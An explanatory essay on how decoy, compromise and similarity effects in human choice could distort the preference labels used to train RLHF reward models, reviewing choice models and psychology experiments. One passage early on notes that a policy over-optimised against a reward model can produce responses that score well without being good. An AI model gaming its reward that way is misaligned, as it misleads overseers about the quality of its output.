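# Do irrelevant options distort the human preference labels used to train reward models?

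## What is an irrelevant option, and how does a choice become a reward?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgements of their output. Labellers, usually paid contractors, compare several responses to the same prompt. Developers use these comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, which gives each response a score. This training raises the scores of the responses that labellers chose. The developers then train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly.

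In choice theory, an "irrelevant option" is one whose presence should make no difference to how someone compares two others. A person who prefers tea to coffee has no obvious reason to switch to coffee on learning that the café also sells cocoa. Some customers will order the cocoa, so it is irrelevant only to the comparison between tea and coffee. The version of this idea for probabilities, called the independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), is that the odds of choosing A over B do not depend on what other options are available.

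The standard formulas for turning comparisons into rewards all imply IIA, but people sometimes violate it. Psychologists have documented cases in which an option that hardly anyone wants shifts people's choices between the other two. How much this could affect a reward model depends on the choice set (the responses a labeller sees together) and on how developers use the labeller's answer.

### From a prompt to a tuned model

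*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes in detail how OpenAI used RLHF to build InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The researchers began with GPT-3, a model trained only to predict text. They hired about 40 contractors, who wrote good answers to a range of prompts, and trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers. Next, they collected several model responses to each of about 33,000 prompts and had contractors rank the responses to each prompt. They then trained a reward model on the rankings. The reward model was a 6-billion-parameter language model whose final layer they had removed so that it would output a single number for a prompt and a response.

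Nobody judges anything in the last step. The language model answers a prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Researchers call the language model in this role the policy. In its basic form the training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

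where $r(x,y)$ is the reward for response $y$ to prompt $x$, $\pi$ is the policy and $\pi_0$ is the model before this step. The second term, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities have drifted from their starting point, and $\beta$ sets the price of drifting. Ouyang and colleagues added this penalty because a policy trained too hard against a reward model can end up with responses that score well without being good.

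Labellers rarely see every response the model produced. According to *Optimal Design for Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Scheid, Boursier and colleagues, 2024), developers usually sample up to a few dozen responses to a prompt and draw two at random for labelling. The labellers' choices reach the policy only as a reward, a single number per response that contains no information about which other responses they saw.

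### Three formulas and one assumption

Labellers disagree (the InstructGPT contractors agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons), so the formulas deal in probabilities. For two responses, most developers use the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

If responses A and B have exponentiated rewards $e^{r_A} = 3$ and $e^{r_B} = 2$, the formula gives A a share of 3/5, or 60%, and B a share of 40%.

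Fitting a reward model uses the formula in reverse, to infer rewards from choices. The developer looks for the rewards that make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimising the sum of $-\log P$ over all comparisons. For a single pair of responses, the share of labellers who chose each one determines the best-fitting gap between their rewards. If 60 of 100 labellers chose A, the gap is the natural logarithm of 60/40, about 0.41. If 90 did, it is the natural logarithm of 9, about 2.2. Real datasets hold only a few labels for each pair, so the reward model also has to generalise from similar responses. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length text on the theory of deep learning, describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences. Because only differences count, adding 10 to the reward of every response to a prompt leaves all the probabilities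 unchanged.

The softmax choice model extends the formula to a choice set $S$ of any size:

$$P(A \mid S) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{\sum_{j \in S} e^{r_j}}$$

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) proposed it as a common template for learning rewards from many kinds of human behaviour, such as physically correcting a robot or switching it off. Their version multiplies each reward by a coefficient for how reliably the person picks the best option. When the coefficient is zero, the person chooses at random, and as it grows, they come to pick the best option almost every time. A comparison of two responses is the special case in which $S$ has two members.

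*RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2024) describes how people would have to choose for the softmax formula to hold. Suppose everyone shares a base reward for each response, and each person adds a private random amount to it, drawn separately for every response from a bell-like curve called the Gumbel distribution. If people then pick the response with the highest total, their choices follow the softmax model exactly. Because the draws are separate, a person's unusual liking for one response is no clue to how they feel about another, even a very similar one.

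For a full ranking, the Plackett-Luce model applies the softmax choice model repeatedly. The labeller picks the best response from the whole set, then the best of what remains, and so on:

$$P(A \succ B \succ C) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}+e^{r_C}} \times \frac{e^{r_B}}{e^{r_B}+e^{r_C}}$$

Xu and colleagues define IIA as the requirement that the ratio of two choice probabilities be the same in every choice set that contains both options. The softmax model implies IIA because the denominators cancel when A's share is divided by B's, which leaves $e^{r_A - r_B}$ whatever else is in $S$. Adding a response C with an exponentiated reward of 1 to the example raises the total from 5 to 6, and the shares become 3/6, 2/6 and 1/6, or 50%, 33% and 17%. A loses ten percentage points and B about seven, but the odds between them are still 3 to 2. Under IIA, a new option takes share from the existing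 options in proportion to what they already had.

Plackett-Luce rankings behave the same way. With exponentiated rewards of 3, 2 and 1, A ranks above B in three of the six possible orders: A-B-C with probability 1/3, A-C-B with 1/6 and C-A-B with 1/10. These add up to 60%, the same probability as when A and B are compared alone. The result is general, because the model is equivalent to sorting responses by each one's base reward plus its own random amount, and the order of A and B depends only on their two totals.

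The assumption is harder to see in the Bradley-Terry model, which compares only two options at a time. It enters because the model gives each response a single reward, whichever response it is compared with. The odds must therefore multiply, so if the odds of A beating B are 3 to 2 and the odds of B beating C are 2 to 1, the odds of A beating C must be 3 to 1. A developer who fits these rewards to choices that labellers made from a longer list also assumes that the rest of the list didn't influence those choices. *From Approximation to Emergence* calls the model a "local approximation to a complex feedback process", which seems fair. Developers use it because it is simple and works tolerably well, and they don't need to believe it is a law of human judgement to do so.

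### What "the third option changed the preference" can mean

Regularity is a weaker condition than IIA. It requires that adding an option never raises the share of people who choose an existing one. Choice probabilities that satisfy IIA also satisfy regularity, because a new option reduces the existing options' shares proportionally, so none of them can rise. But choice probabilities can satisfy regularity and still violate IIA, as these invented shares show.

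| Choice set | A | B | C | Odds of A to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B only | 60% | 40% | – | 3 to 2 |
| C added, IIA holds | 50% | 33% | 17% | 3 to 2 |
| C added, odds change, regularity holds | 50% | 20% | 30% | 5 to 2 |
| C added, regularity fails | 65% | 26% | 9% | 5 to 2 |

When C takes 30%, the odds between A and B change, possibly without anyone changing their mind about A and B. Half of B's supporters and a sixth of A's may like C better than either. A group of people with stable rankings can therefore make choices that violate IIA.

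Where C takes 9%, A's share is five points higher than it was in the pair. If the two groups of people are comparable, at least five in every hundred would choose B from the pair but A from the set of three. No mix of people with fixed rankings could produce those shares. A softmax reward model fitted to the three-option choices would learn the same gap between A and B in both cases, because the odds are 5 to 2 in each, so the fitted gap would not reflect this difference.

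The share of people choosing each option cannot directly show whether any one person reversed a preference. If equal numbers of people switched from A to B and from B to A when C was added, the shares would stay the same. To detect a reversal, an experimenter has to give both choice sets to the same person and allow for reversals that happen without an added option. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) offers a rough baseline for such reversals. Ten participants judged the same pairs of responses again after three days, with their earlier answers hidden, and preferred the same response in 68% of 75 comparisons. The sample is tiny and the task unusual (judging how an assistant should use what it remembers about a user), but an experiment that attributed every reversal to an added option would count too many.

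### What labellers see

Protocols published in 2025 and 2026 for labelling text usually show two responses side by side. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, attributes the continued use of pairs to their simplicity and their fit with probabilistic choice models. In *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), Wang, Zeng and colleagues had three to five labellers judge each pair on a six-step scale, from one response being much better to the other being much better, with a separate button for "neither response is valid". Their dataset has 40,476 samples. MultiPref, which *ResponseRank* (2025) uses for its experiments, has 10,461 pairs with four judgements each, two from people with a graduate degree in the relevant field and two from ordinary crowdworkers. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), people labelled some of the pairs, and language models labelled others using the human labels as examples.

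Some projects make the comparison slower or more structured. For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), at least three labellers read each pair of long research reports and chose the one they preferred, with no ties allowed. The guidelines suggested spending 10 to 15 minutes on each pair. For *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences* (2026), labellers scored each response separately for qualities such as factual grounding and safety before comparing the responses side by side.

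Larger choice sets are less common but still in use. InstructGPT is the best-known case. To speed up the work, Ouyang and colleagues showed labellers between four and nine responses at once and split each ranking into all its pairs, which gives 6 pairs from a list of four and 36 from a list of nine. They fitted the reward model to these pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss. Splitting rankings this way is legitimate if they follow the Plackett-Luce model, because the chance that A ranks above B is then the same in a list of nine as in a list of two. Otherwise, the seven other responses in a list of nine may have influenced how the labeller ordered A and B, and the stored pair does not include them.

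In the largest recent example, *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) collected 233,319 comparisons by having labellers in five countries choose one response from four, which they describe as the usual maximum for preference datasets. For the opening turn of each conversation, they prompted a model to write three responses reflecting different values and added a default response as the fourth, because, they argue, ordinary sampling gives people four versions of much the same answer. They cite survey research on how strongly the preselection of candidates can affect conclusions about what people want, but their concern is with options missing from the set. For example, someone offered only an apple and a banana cannot reveal a taste for mamey. They did not test whether the presence of the apple affects the choice between the banana and the mamey.

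Ranked sets also appear in benchmarks that use human judgements to test reward models. For *EditScore* (2025), pairs of experts sorted five edited images into tiers, with ties allowed, and the researchers converted the tiers into pairwise preferences. *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026) ranks sets of research reports by scores from AI judges, with people checking the labels, and marks the top report "chosen" and the others "rejected". The training dataset in *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026) has a similar structure. Nearly every prompt has one accepted response, most often written by an expert, and usually two or three rejected ones from different language models.

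Ordinary product use can also produce choices from several options. If a product suggests three replies and records which one the user sends, it collects the same kind of data as a labelling project, with one option chosen and two passed over. The formats above come from published research, and AI companies may use different ones for their own products.

Best-of-N selection hides the choice set most thoroughly. A developer samples N responses, a labeller or an automatic judge picks the best, and the dataset records that winner against one loser, either a random one or the worst. When N is 2, this is an ordinary comparison. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, analysed an idealised version in which the selector always picks the response with the highest hidden reward, so the other options cannot distort the choice. Even then, the resulting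 pairs do not fit the Bradley-Terry model exactly. The better response wins every time the same two responses are paired in the data, but the model gives a probability of 100% only when the gap in reward is infinite. They show that, as N grows, the fitted reward approaches one that ranks responses correctly, if the developer keeps the rewards within bounds.

If the selector made softmax choices and the loser were drawn at random, this problem would not arise. The ratio of records of A beating B to records of B beating A would be $e^{r_A - r_B}$ for every set containing both, and the Bradley-Terry fit would recover the right reward gap. IIA makes it harmless to discard the rest of the choice set. Without it, the odds between the same two responses can depend on which others the selector saw, and a file of winners and losers does not record which others were shown.

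## How can an added option change a choice between two others?

Suppose a labeller judges responses on accuracy and brevity, each scored from 0 to 10. Response A scores 9 for accuracy and 4 for brevity, written (9, 4), and response B scores (6, 8). A is more accurate but longer, so the choice depends on how much the labeller cares about each quality. A labeller who gives accuracy a weight of 4 and brevity a weight of 3 would value both responses equally, at 48. The effects below matter most for labellers who are close to indifferent between A and B.

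The table shows three responses that someone might add to the pair, with the effect that each should produce.

| Added response | How it compares | Effect | Predicted change | Assumption that fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (8, 3) | Worse than A on both qualities, more accurate than B | Attraction | A's share rises | Regularity, and therefore IIA |
| (10, 1) | More accurate than A but far longer, so A is now in the middle | Compromise | A gains relative to B | IIA, and sometimes regularity |
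| (9.2, 3.8) | Nearly the same as A | Similarity | A loses relative to B | IIA |

The response (8, 3) is a decoy, A is its target and B is the competitor. Hardly anyone should choose the decoy, because A beats it on both qualities. If no one chooses it, then under IIA the shares of A and B should not change. The attraction effect is a rise in A's share when the decoy is added, which violates regularity.

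The extreme response (10, 1) will appeal to a few labellers who care about little except accuracy, most of whom would otherwise have chosen A. The compromise effect raises the odds of choosing A over B, because A is now the middle option. A's total share can therefore go up or down, and regularity fails only if A gains more from B than it loses to the extreme response.

Labellers who prefer accuracy split between A and its close substitute, while those who prefer brevity still choose B. A's share falls by more than IIA allows, but neither A's nor B's share has to rise, so regularity still holds.

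Both (10, 1) and (9.2, 3.8) are more accurate and longer than A, but they should move the odds between A and B in opposite directions because they are at different distances from A. No theory gives the exact distance at which the direction changes. A response at an intermediate distance could produce both effects at once and leave the odds roughly unchanged. These three effects are also the standard examples in machine learning of why a ranking might depend on the other options available. Pfannschmidt, Gupta and Hüllermeier (2018), in *Deep Architectures for Learning Context-dependent Ranking Functions*, cite them as the reason for building models that score an item together with its alternatives.

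### The first attraction experiment

The earliest evidence for all three effects came from students choosing between options such as products and gambles. *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives* (Huber, Payne and Puto, 1982) introduced the attraction effect with 153 business students and six kinds of choice: cars, restaurants, beers, lotteries, film and television sets. Each option had two attributes. In the beer problem, one six-pack cost $1.80 and had a quality rating of 50, while the other cost $2.60 and was rated 70. A decoy for the cheaper beer also cost $1.80 but was rated only 40.

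Different groups of students saw decoys next to different options. On average, adding a decoy raised the target's share by 9.2 percentage points. One car's share rose from 44% to 66%. The average rise was 16 points for television sets and only 2 for lotteries. Regularity failed in 18 of the 24 comparisons. This was new, since the psychologist Duncan Luce had remarked in 1977 that regularity was the only general property of choice probabilities that experiments had not refuted. Huber and colleagues suggest that the effect did not appear in earlier experiments because the added options were good enough to take a substantial share, which hid any distortion among the rest. In this experiment, students chose the decoys about 2% of the time.

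The evidence about individuals was much weaker. Two weeks later, 93 of the students chose again from the same sets, with the decoys removed. The target's share was 56% with the decoy and 53% without it. Apart from the few cases where students had chosen the decoy itself, they switched between target and competitor in 109 of 541 cases. In 69 of these they switched from the target to the competitor once the decoy was gone, and in 40 they switched the other way. If those 40 switches were ordinary inconsistency, about as many of the 69 probably were too, which leaves a net effect of 29 choices, or 5% of the 541. The imbalance was statistically significant, but only marginally so when the researchers counted choices of the decoy as moves away from the target. They suspected that many students had repeated their earlier answers, which would make the effect look smaller than it was.

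### Middle options and choices people have to defend

Simonson (1989), in *Choice Based on Reasons*, predicted the compromise effect, in which an option gains share when it is the middle one, and then tested it on 372 marketing students. The five calculators in the study ranged from one with 8 functions and a 1% chance of needing repair to one with 40 functions and a 9% chance. Each student saw three neighbouring models. Students chose the 16-function model 48% of the time when it was in the middle and 26% of the time when it was at the end. Across 11 such comparisons in five product categories, an option's share was on average 17.5 percentage points higher when it was in the middle. Nine of the differences were statistically significant, one of them only at the 10% level.

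A middle option might do well in such sets just because of which rivals it faces. Simonson's test with calculator batteries avoids this problem. Students chose between a battery that lasted 12 hours, with a 2% chance of corrosion, and one that lasted 14 hours, with a 4% chance. They also read about a third battery that was out of stock, so it could not draw students away from the other two. When the third battery lasted 16 hours and had a 6% chance of corrosion, 60% chose the 14-hour battery. When it lasted 10 hours and had no chance of corrosion, 34% did.

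The same study repeated the attraction experiment with beers and cars. One car had better ride quality and the other had better fuel economy. Without a decoy, 39% of students chose the smoother car. When the decoy was slightly worse than the smoother car, 62% chose the smoother car and 33% the economical one. When the decoy was slightly worse than the economical car instead, 23% chose the smoother car and 76% the economical one. Changing the decoy shifted the odds between the same two cars from almost 2 to 1 in favour of the smoother one to more than 3 to 1 against it.

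Simonson also varied whether students expected to defend their choices. He promised half of them confidentiality and told the rest that classmates would see their choices listed by name and might ask them to explain. The attraction effect, measured as the difference in an option's share between when it was the target and when it was the competitor, was about 17 points larger among students told to expect scrutiny. The compromise effect was only 2.6 points larger, which was not statistically significant, although the difference had been significant in a pilot study with 147 students. The warning may have been too weak, because students who received it rated their chance of having to justify a choice at only 4.2 on a scale from 0 to 10. At Simonson's own university, where more students seem to have believed the warning, it did strengthen the compromise effect.

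### Close substitutes

*Elimination by Aspects* (Tversky, 1972) gives the classic account of the similarity effect. It describes choice as ruling out options, one requirement at a time, until one is left. A traveller might first rule out every hotel with fewer than three stars, then every hotel too far from the beach. Different people start with different requirements, and the theory treats the order as random.

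If half of the labellers first check whether a response is accurate enough and the other half first check whether it is short enough, A and B each get 50% of the choices, because the accuracy requirement eliminates B and the length requirement eliminates A. When (9.2, 3.8) is added as a substitute for A, both meet the accuracy requirement and split that half, so each gets 25% while B keeps 50%. Under the softmax choice model, three responses of equal reward would get a third each. Exploring Economics' *the quirks of human decisions* gives the same arithmetic for record albums, where two albums by the rapper Drake get a quarter of the choices each and an album by another artist keeps half.

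Tversky tested elimination by aspects on three tasks: judging numbers of dots, choosing between gambles and picking the best college applicant. The dots differed in only one respect, while the gambles and applicants had several attributes that two options could share. The softmax rule held up reasonably well for the dots. For gambles and applicants, an added option took more choices from the one it resembled than the softmax rule predicts, which is consistent with elimination by aspects.

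However, elimination by aspects cannot explain the attraction effect. In this theory, an added option can only compete with the existing options or give people more ways to eliminate them. It cannot make an existing option more likely to be chosen, so the theory obeys regularity. The theory also predicts that an added option will take the most choices from the options it resembles. But a decoy resembles its target more than it resembles the competitor, and it makes people more likely to choose the target. Huber and colleagues therefore presented their result as a reversal of the similarity effect as well as a failure of regularity.

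### The decoy changes how much a difference counts

One explanation, called range-frequency theory, is that people judge the size of a difference by the range of values in front of them and by the other values that fall within it. With only A and B, brevity ranges from 4 to 8, so B's 4-point advantage covers the whole range. The decoy (8, 3) stretches the range to 5 points, so B's advantage covers only four-fifths of it and may feel smaller. The decoy's accuracy score also falls between those of A and B, which may make A's lead on accuracy feel larger.

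It also predicts a compromise effect. Adding an option at (10, 1) shrinks the gap in brevity between A and B to 57% of the range but the gap in accuracy only to 75%, which favours A. But an option at (9.2, 3.8) hardly changes either range, so the similarity effect needs a different explanation.

Huber and colleagues tested these ideas by varying where they put the decoy. Decoys that stretched the range on the target's weaker attribute raised the target's share by 13 points on average. Decoys that stretched the range twice as far had the same average effect, although they should have worked better if range alone explained the result. Decoys that only added a value between the two options on the target's stronger attribute raised its share by 4 points, which was not statistically significant. Decoys that did both things, as (8, 3) does, raised it by 8 points. The researchers concluded that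 a simple range explanation was not enough, and noted that decoys seemed to work best when they were nearest to the target relative to the competitor.

If the explanation is right, the shift looks like an error, because a labeller who would give up three points of accuracy for four of brevity in one set but not in another has learned nothing new about the two responses. Still, judging values relative to one another may have benefits elsewhere. *Clarifying the role of an unavailable distractor in human multiattribute choice* reanalyses five datasets, covering 144 participants, in which people chose quickly between two gambles while a third was visible but unavailable. A model in which people distort values within each attribute before combining them reproduced the decoy effects, and the paper describes this model as "normatively meaningful".

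Each choice in that study had a correct answer, the gamble with the higher expected value (prize times probability). A distractor similar to the better gamble made people more accurate if it was inferior and less accurate if it was superior. The distractor's effect therefore depended on which gamble it resembled and how good it was.

### The decoy supplies a reason

Simonson's explanation concerns people who cannot settle a trade-off. A labeller torn between accuracy and brevity can argue for A or for B, but either argument depends on a debatable view of which quality matters more. Adding the decoy (8, 3) gives the labeller a reason to choose A that doesn't depend on taste, because A is better than the decoy in every respect. This doesn't show that A is better than B, but it can break the tie. If the added option is (10, 1), the labeller can justify A as a sensible compromise.

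Simonson recorded 21 graduate students thinking aloud as they chose. When rating what mattered in a supermarket, one student had given distance 10 out of 10 and variety 4. This student first picked the nearest shop, then noticed that the shop with the most variety beat the decoy on both variety and distance, and switched to it. Students who chose a target without starting from their most important attribute tended to talk longer and to say that the choice was hard. Only 39% of these choices matched the students' earlier importance ratings, compared with more than 80% of the others.

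The explanation predicts that people will shift more when they have to answer for their choices, and the results for attraction fit that prediction. In another of Simonson's studies, 100 students rated a choice as easier to justify and less open to criticism when it dominated another option (beat it on every attribute). They rated middle options as less open to criticism but no easier to justify, and some described people who pick them as "wishy washy". This may be why the warning about scrutiny affected compromise less consistently. Labellers whose supervisors audit their work, or who must write a rationale, may be more like the students who expected scrutiny than those who were promised confidentiality.

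A desire to have good reasons for a choice could add to the effect in people, but it can't be the only cause. *Why Contextual Preference Reversals Maximize Expected Value* (Howes, Warren and colleagues, 2016) lists experiments that found similar shifts in birds, bees and amoeba-like organisms, which don't expect to justify their choices. People also show these shifts when comparing the areas of rectangles.

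On this account, the shift is mostly an error from the developer's point of view, because the labeller has recorded a preference for A over B based on how A compares with the decoy. The error is forgivable, since a person who needs a tie-breaker presumably doesn't mind much which response wins. Some rules that refer to the whole set are also reasonable. Huber and colleagues mention a diner who never orders the most expensive dish. Similarly, a labeller who never picks the longest response would reject A in the pair but might choose it once (10, 1) appeared, because A would no longer be the longest.

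### Comparisons build up

In a third family of explanations, a preference forms from many small comparisons. In the simplest version, which Huber and colleagues considered, the labeller counts how many comparisons each answer wins. A and B each win one comparison against the other. Against the decoy, A wins on both accuracy and brevity, while B wins only on brevity. A has three wins and B has two, so the labeller chooses A.

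Decision field theory, which Howes and colleagues review along with its successors, models a choice as a process over time instead of a tally. The labeller's attention jumps between attributes. At each moment, every option gains or loses support depending on how it compares with the others on the attribute the labeller is considering. The labeller chooses the first option to gain enough support.

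Suppose attention goes to accuracy four-sevenths of the time and to brevity three-sevenths, the weights that made A and B tie. On accuracy, A is 2 points above the average of the other two responses, B is 2.5 below and the decoy is 0.5 above. On brevity, A is 1.5 below, B is 4.5 above and the decoy is 3 below. On average, A and B each gain half a point of support per moment and the decoy loses one point, so these comparisons alone leave A and B tied. The theory also assumes that options inhibit one another, and that similar options do so more strongly. When an option's support turns negative, this effect reverses and the option raises the support of the others. The decoy is more similar to A than to B, so it raises A's support more, which breaks the tie in A's favour.

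The similarity effect occurs because the labeller's attention jumps between accuracy and brevity. Preference for both A and (9.2, 3.8) rises while the labeller is thinking about accuracy, so those two options split the choices that either could have won. Only preference for B rises while the labeller is thinking about brevity.

In a rival model, the leaky competing accumulator, people give disadvantages more weight than advantages. A simplified version counts disadvantages double and keeps the weights of 4 and 3. Compared with the decoy, A is one point better on each attribute, for a score of 7. B is five points better on brevity and two points worse on accuracy, for a score of 15 minus 16, or −1. Compared with the extreme response (10, 1), A scores 1 and B scores −11, so this version also produces a compromise effect. But its result for the close substitute is wrong, with A at −1 and B at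 −13, so doubling the disadvantages can't explain the similarity effect by itself.

The main attraction of these models is that one process could produce all three effects, but its parts have to be in the right proportions. A later model, the multiattribute linear ballistic accumulator, treats choice as a race between options and assumes that people pay more attention to a comparison when the values are close. Howes and colleagues note that it is easier to fit to data than its predecessors and performs impressively against decision field theory. Tsetsos, Chater and Usher (2015), in *Examining the mechanisms underlying contextual preference reversal*, object that it depends on a "fine balance" between two opposing factors, so small changes to the options can upset its predictions. They also argue that it only partly explains the compromise effect. Tsetsos and Usher have a stake in the argument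 because they have worked on competing models.

Decision field theory predicts that the attraction and compromise effects grow as people deliberate, because inhibition takes time to build up. Consistent with this, experiments that put people under time pressure have generally found smaller effects. But Howes and colleagues also apply their quite different model to time pressure, so this finding does not show which model is right.

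These models mainly describe how people choose, and they can be right whether or not the shift in choice is a mistake. Some of their supporters do call it a mistake. The developers of the leaky competing accumulator, for example, see it as evidence of a limit on human rationality and as a side effect of mechanisms that serve other purposes.

### The labeller learns from the choice set

Howes and colleagues argue that the shift can be the right response to uncertainty, since people don't know exactly what an option is worth to them. In their model, someone choosing between gambles roughly calculates each one's value and also judges, with some mistakes, which has the higher prize and which has the better odds. The person then picks the gamble with the highest expected value given both kinds of evidence.

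A decoy can affect a choice by giving the labeller information about quality. Suppose each response's quality is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and a labeller has no idea how good A and B are. The best guess for each is 1/2. If the labeller then sees that A is better than a third response, the decoy, in every respect, the best guess for A rises to 2/3, the average of the higher of two random draws. B is better than the decoy in one way and worse in another, so the best guess for B stays at about 1/2. The labeller now has a reason to choose A even if they don't care about looking sensible. A labeller who already knew exactly how good A and B were would learn nothing from the comparison, so the decoy shouldn't change their choice.

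In simulations, a chooser who used both kinds of evidence earned more than one who relied on rough calculation alone. The model also matched the results of an earlier experiment with gambles. In one problem, people chose between an 83% chance of $12 and a 67% chance of $15, each worth about $10 on average. One version added a 78% chance of $10, which is worse than the first gamble on both counts, and another added a 62% chance of $13, which is worse than the second on both counts. In about 20% of such pairs of problems, people both times chose the gamble that dominated the decoy. The model correctly predicted shifts in three conditions and none in the fourth. It also produces the compromise and similarity effects. One set of experiments supported its predictions for options that are visible but unavailable, but others did not.

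If people rely on the decoy because they are unsure, the shift should weaken when they have better information or when the options are clearly different. Farmer, Warren and colleagues (2017) point out in *The Effect of Expected Value on Attraction Effect Preference Reversals* that earlier demonstrations used options of nearly equal value, so people lost little by shifting. The effect shrank when experimenters made one option clearly more valuable or described the attributes more fully. The reasons explanation predicts much the same, however, because people who know what they want don't need the decoy to give them a reason to choose.

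Whether an option acts as a decoy also depends on the person choosing. In *Ethical choice reversals*, Hao and Lewis (2024) found the same kind of shift across three sets of experiments on ethical decisions, in which people had to trade one group's welfare against another's. Differences in how people ranked the attributes explained part of the variation in who shifted. In the running example, a labeller who likes long answers would see (8, 3) as better than A in one respect. A would not dominate (8, 3) for this labeller, so adding it shouldn't help A in the same way.

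The strongest argument for calling the shift an error is that experimenters can produce it in either direction. Adding (8, 3) favours A, while adding (5, 7), which is worse than B on both qualities, favours B. A and B are the same in both cases, so at least one of these shifts must lead away from the better response. Howes and colleagues claim only that the policy leads to better choices on average, for someone who doesn't know that the decoy was added deliberately. Responses sampled for labelling aren't chosen as decoys, but chance largely determines which flawed response appears beside A. Even a labeller who makes the best use of the evidence in each set could therefore judge the same two responses differently from one set to another.

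## When do these effects appear, fade or reverse?

In most experiments on the attraction effect, people read two numbers for each option, such as a price and a quality rating. Since 2014, researchers have argued about whether the effect still appears when people see, taste or read about the options instead. Labellers usually judge options in this second way, because they read whole responses and must assess accuracy themselves. Researchers on both sides have said much less about the compromise and similarity effects.

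### Numbers, pictures and tastes

*The Limits of Attraction* (Frederick, Lee and Baskin, 2014) reports 38 studies. In the first 19, people learned about at least one attribute without being given a number for it. Some tasted cherry and grape Kool-Aid (a powdered soft drink), with or without a watered-down cup of one flavour as the decoy. Others chose between hotel rooms using a price and a photograph. Others chose between the films *Speed* and *Grease* using short descriptions, with a poor sequel to one of them as the decoy. Each study had between 68 and 681 participants, and the researchers randomly assigned them to see the decoy or not.

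None of the 19 studies produced a significant attraction effect. Adding watered-down grape Kool-Aid cut the share of people choosing ordinary grape from 53% to 39%, but this just missed statistical significance. The only significant change in either direction was in the bottled water study, where adding an unappetising brand called Duck Fart Spring Water cut the target's share from 70% to 52%. Frederick and colleagues call such a fall a repulsion effect.

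We would expect the target's share to fall somewhat, because the decoys took up to 13% of the choices and some of those people would otherwise have picked the target. The researchers' significance tests allow for this, but they test regularity, whereas a softmax reward model depends on the odds between target and competitor. Among people who did not choose the decoy, the target's share rose in six of the 19 studies, fell in 12 and barely moved in one. There is still no sign of a general attraction effect, although the hotel study looks different on this measure, with the target's share rising from 70% to 77%.

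The more informative studies kept the options the same and changed only how people learned about them. In one, people chose between a 73% chance of winning $197 and a 28% chance of winning $516. The decoy was a 23% chance of winning $507, worse than the second gamble on both counts. Some participants read the probabilities as numbers, while others saw a wheel with the winning portion shaded. In a study of televisions, researchers showed picture quality either as a rating out of ten or as a sample image. The decoy cost $11 less than the television it was meant to make more appealing, but had a much worse picture.

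| Choice | Format of the attribute | Target's share without decoy | Target's share with decoy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambles for $197 or $516 | Number | 14% | 28% |
| Gambles for $197 or $516 | Wheel | 24% | 26% |
| Gambles for $12 or $33 | Number | 21% | 37% |
| Gambles for $12 or $33 | Wheel | 34% | 35% |
| Televisions for $503 or $350 | Rating | 33% | 57% |
| Televisions for $503 or $350 | Sample image | 53% | 35% |

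The decoy helped the target in all three comparisons when people saw numbers and in none when they saw pictures. The fall from 53% to 35% was marginally significant, and it did not recur when the researchers repeated the television study with 4,033 web users. In that repeat, the attraction effect appeared with numerical ratings only after the researchers corrected for the many people who seemed to be answering at random.

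However, the format also changed how people chose when there was no decoy. In each gamble study, all but one of the four groups chose the risky gamble at about the same rate. The exception was the group that saw numbers and no decoy. Pictures may have blocked the decoy's influence, as Frederick and colleagues believe. Or the wheel may have made the risky gamble more attractive even without a decoy, leaving the decoy less room to increase how often people chose it.

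Two further studies combined the formats. When people rated the quality of each television image before choosing, the decoy raised the target's share from 34% to 41%, a small but significant effect. When they rated the images after choosing, the share rose from 34% to 37%, which was not significant. But in the equivalent study with gambles, people who first estimated the probabilities from the wheels showed no attraction effect. In some labelling projects, labellers similarly score each response on several qualities before comparing them. The mixed results make it hard to say whether scoring first would lead decoys to affect labellers' choices.

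Frederick and colleagues found the attraction effect in four of the five studies that described every attribute with numbers, and in two of the five that added a picture or a verbal description to the numbers. They found it in none of the 27 studies where people had to judge at least one attribute without a number. These 27 include attempts to replicate five earlier experiments that had reported the effect with more realistic options.

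One replication by Frederick and colleagues is especially relevant to text. In 1987, Ratneshwar, Shocker and Stewart found an attraction effect with products that had both numerical ratings and verbal descriptions of quality. Frederick and colleagues got the same result with the original materials, but the effect disappeared when they removed the numbers and kept the words.

They suggest that numbers matter because people need them to compare rates of exchange between attributes. Suppose one car does 25 miles per gallon and costs $25,000, a second does 35 and costs $35,000, and a third does 36 and costs $42,000. Moving from the first car to the second costs $1,000 for each extra mile per gallon, but moving from the second to the third costs $7,000, which makes the second car look like good value. People can't calculate such rates for flavours. The range explanation of the attraction effect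 doesn't apply to watered-down grape Kool-Aid either, because adding it doesn't widen the range of any attribute on which cherry and grape differ.

*More Evidence Challenging the Robustness and Usefulness of the Attraction Effect* (Yang and Lynn, 2014), published in the same issue of the *Journal of Marketing Research*, reports 91 attempts to produce the effect, using 23 kinds of product. Only 11 (12%) succeeded, significantly fewer than the studies' statistical power would predict if the effect were reliable. Like Frederick's group, Yang and Lynn found that pictures and meaningful verbal descriptions made the effect substantially smaller.

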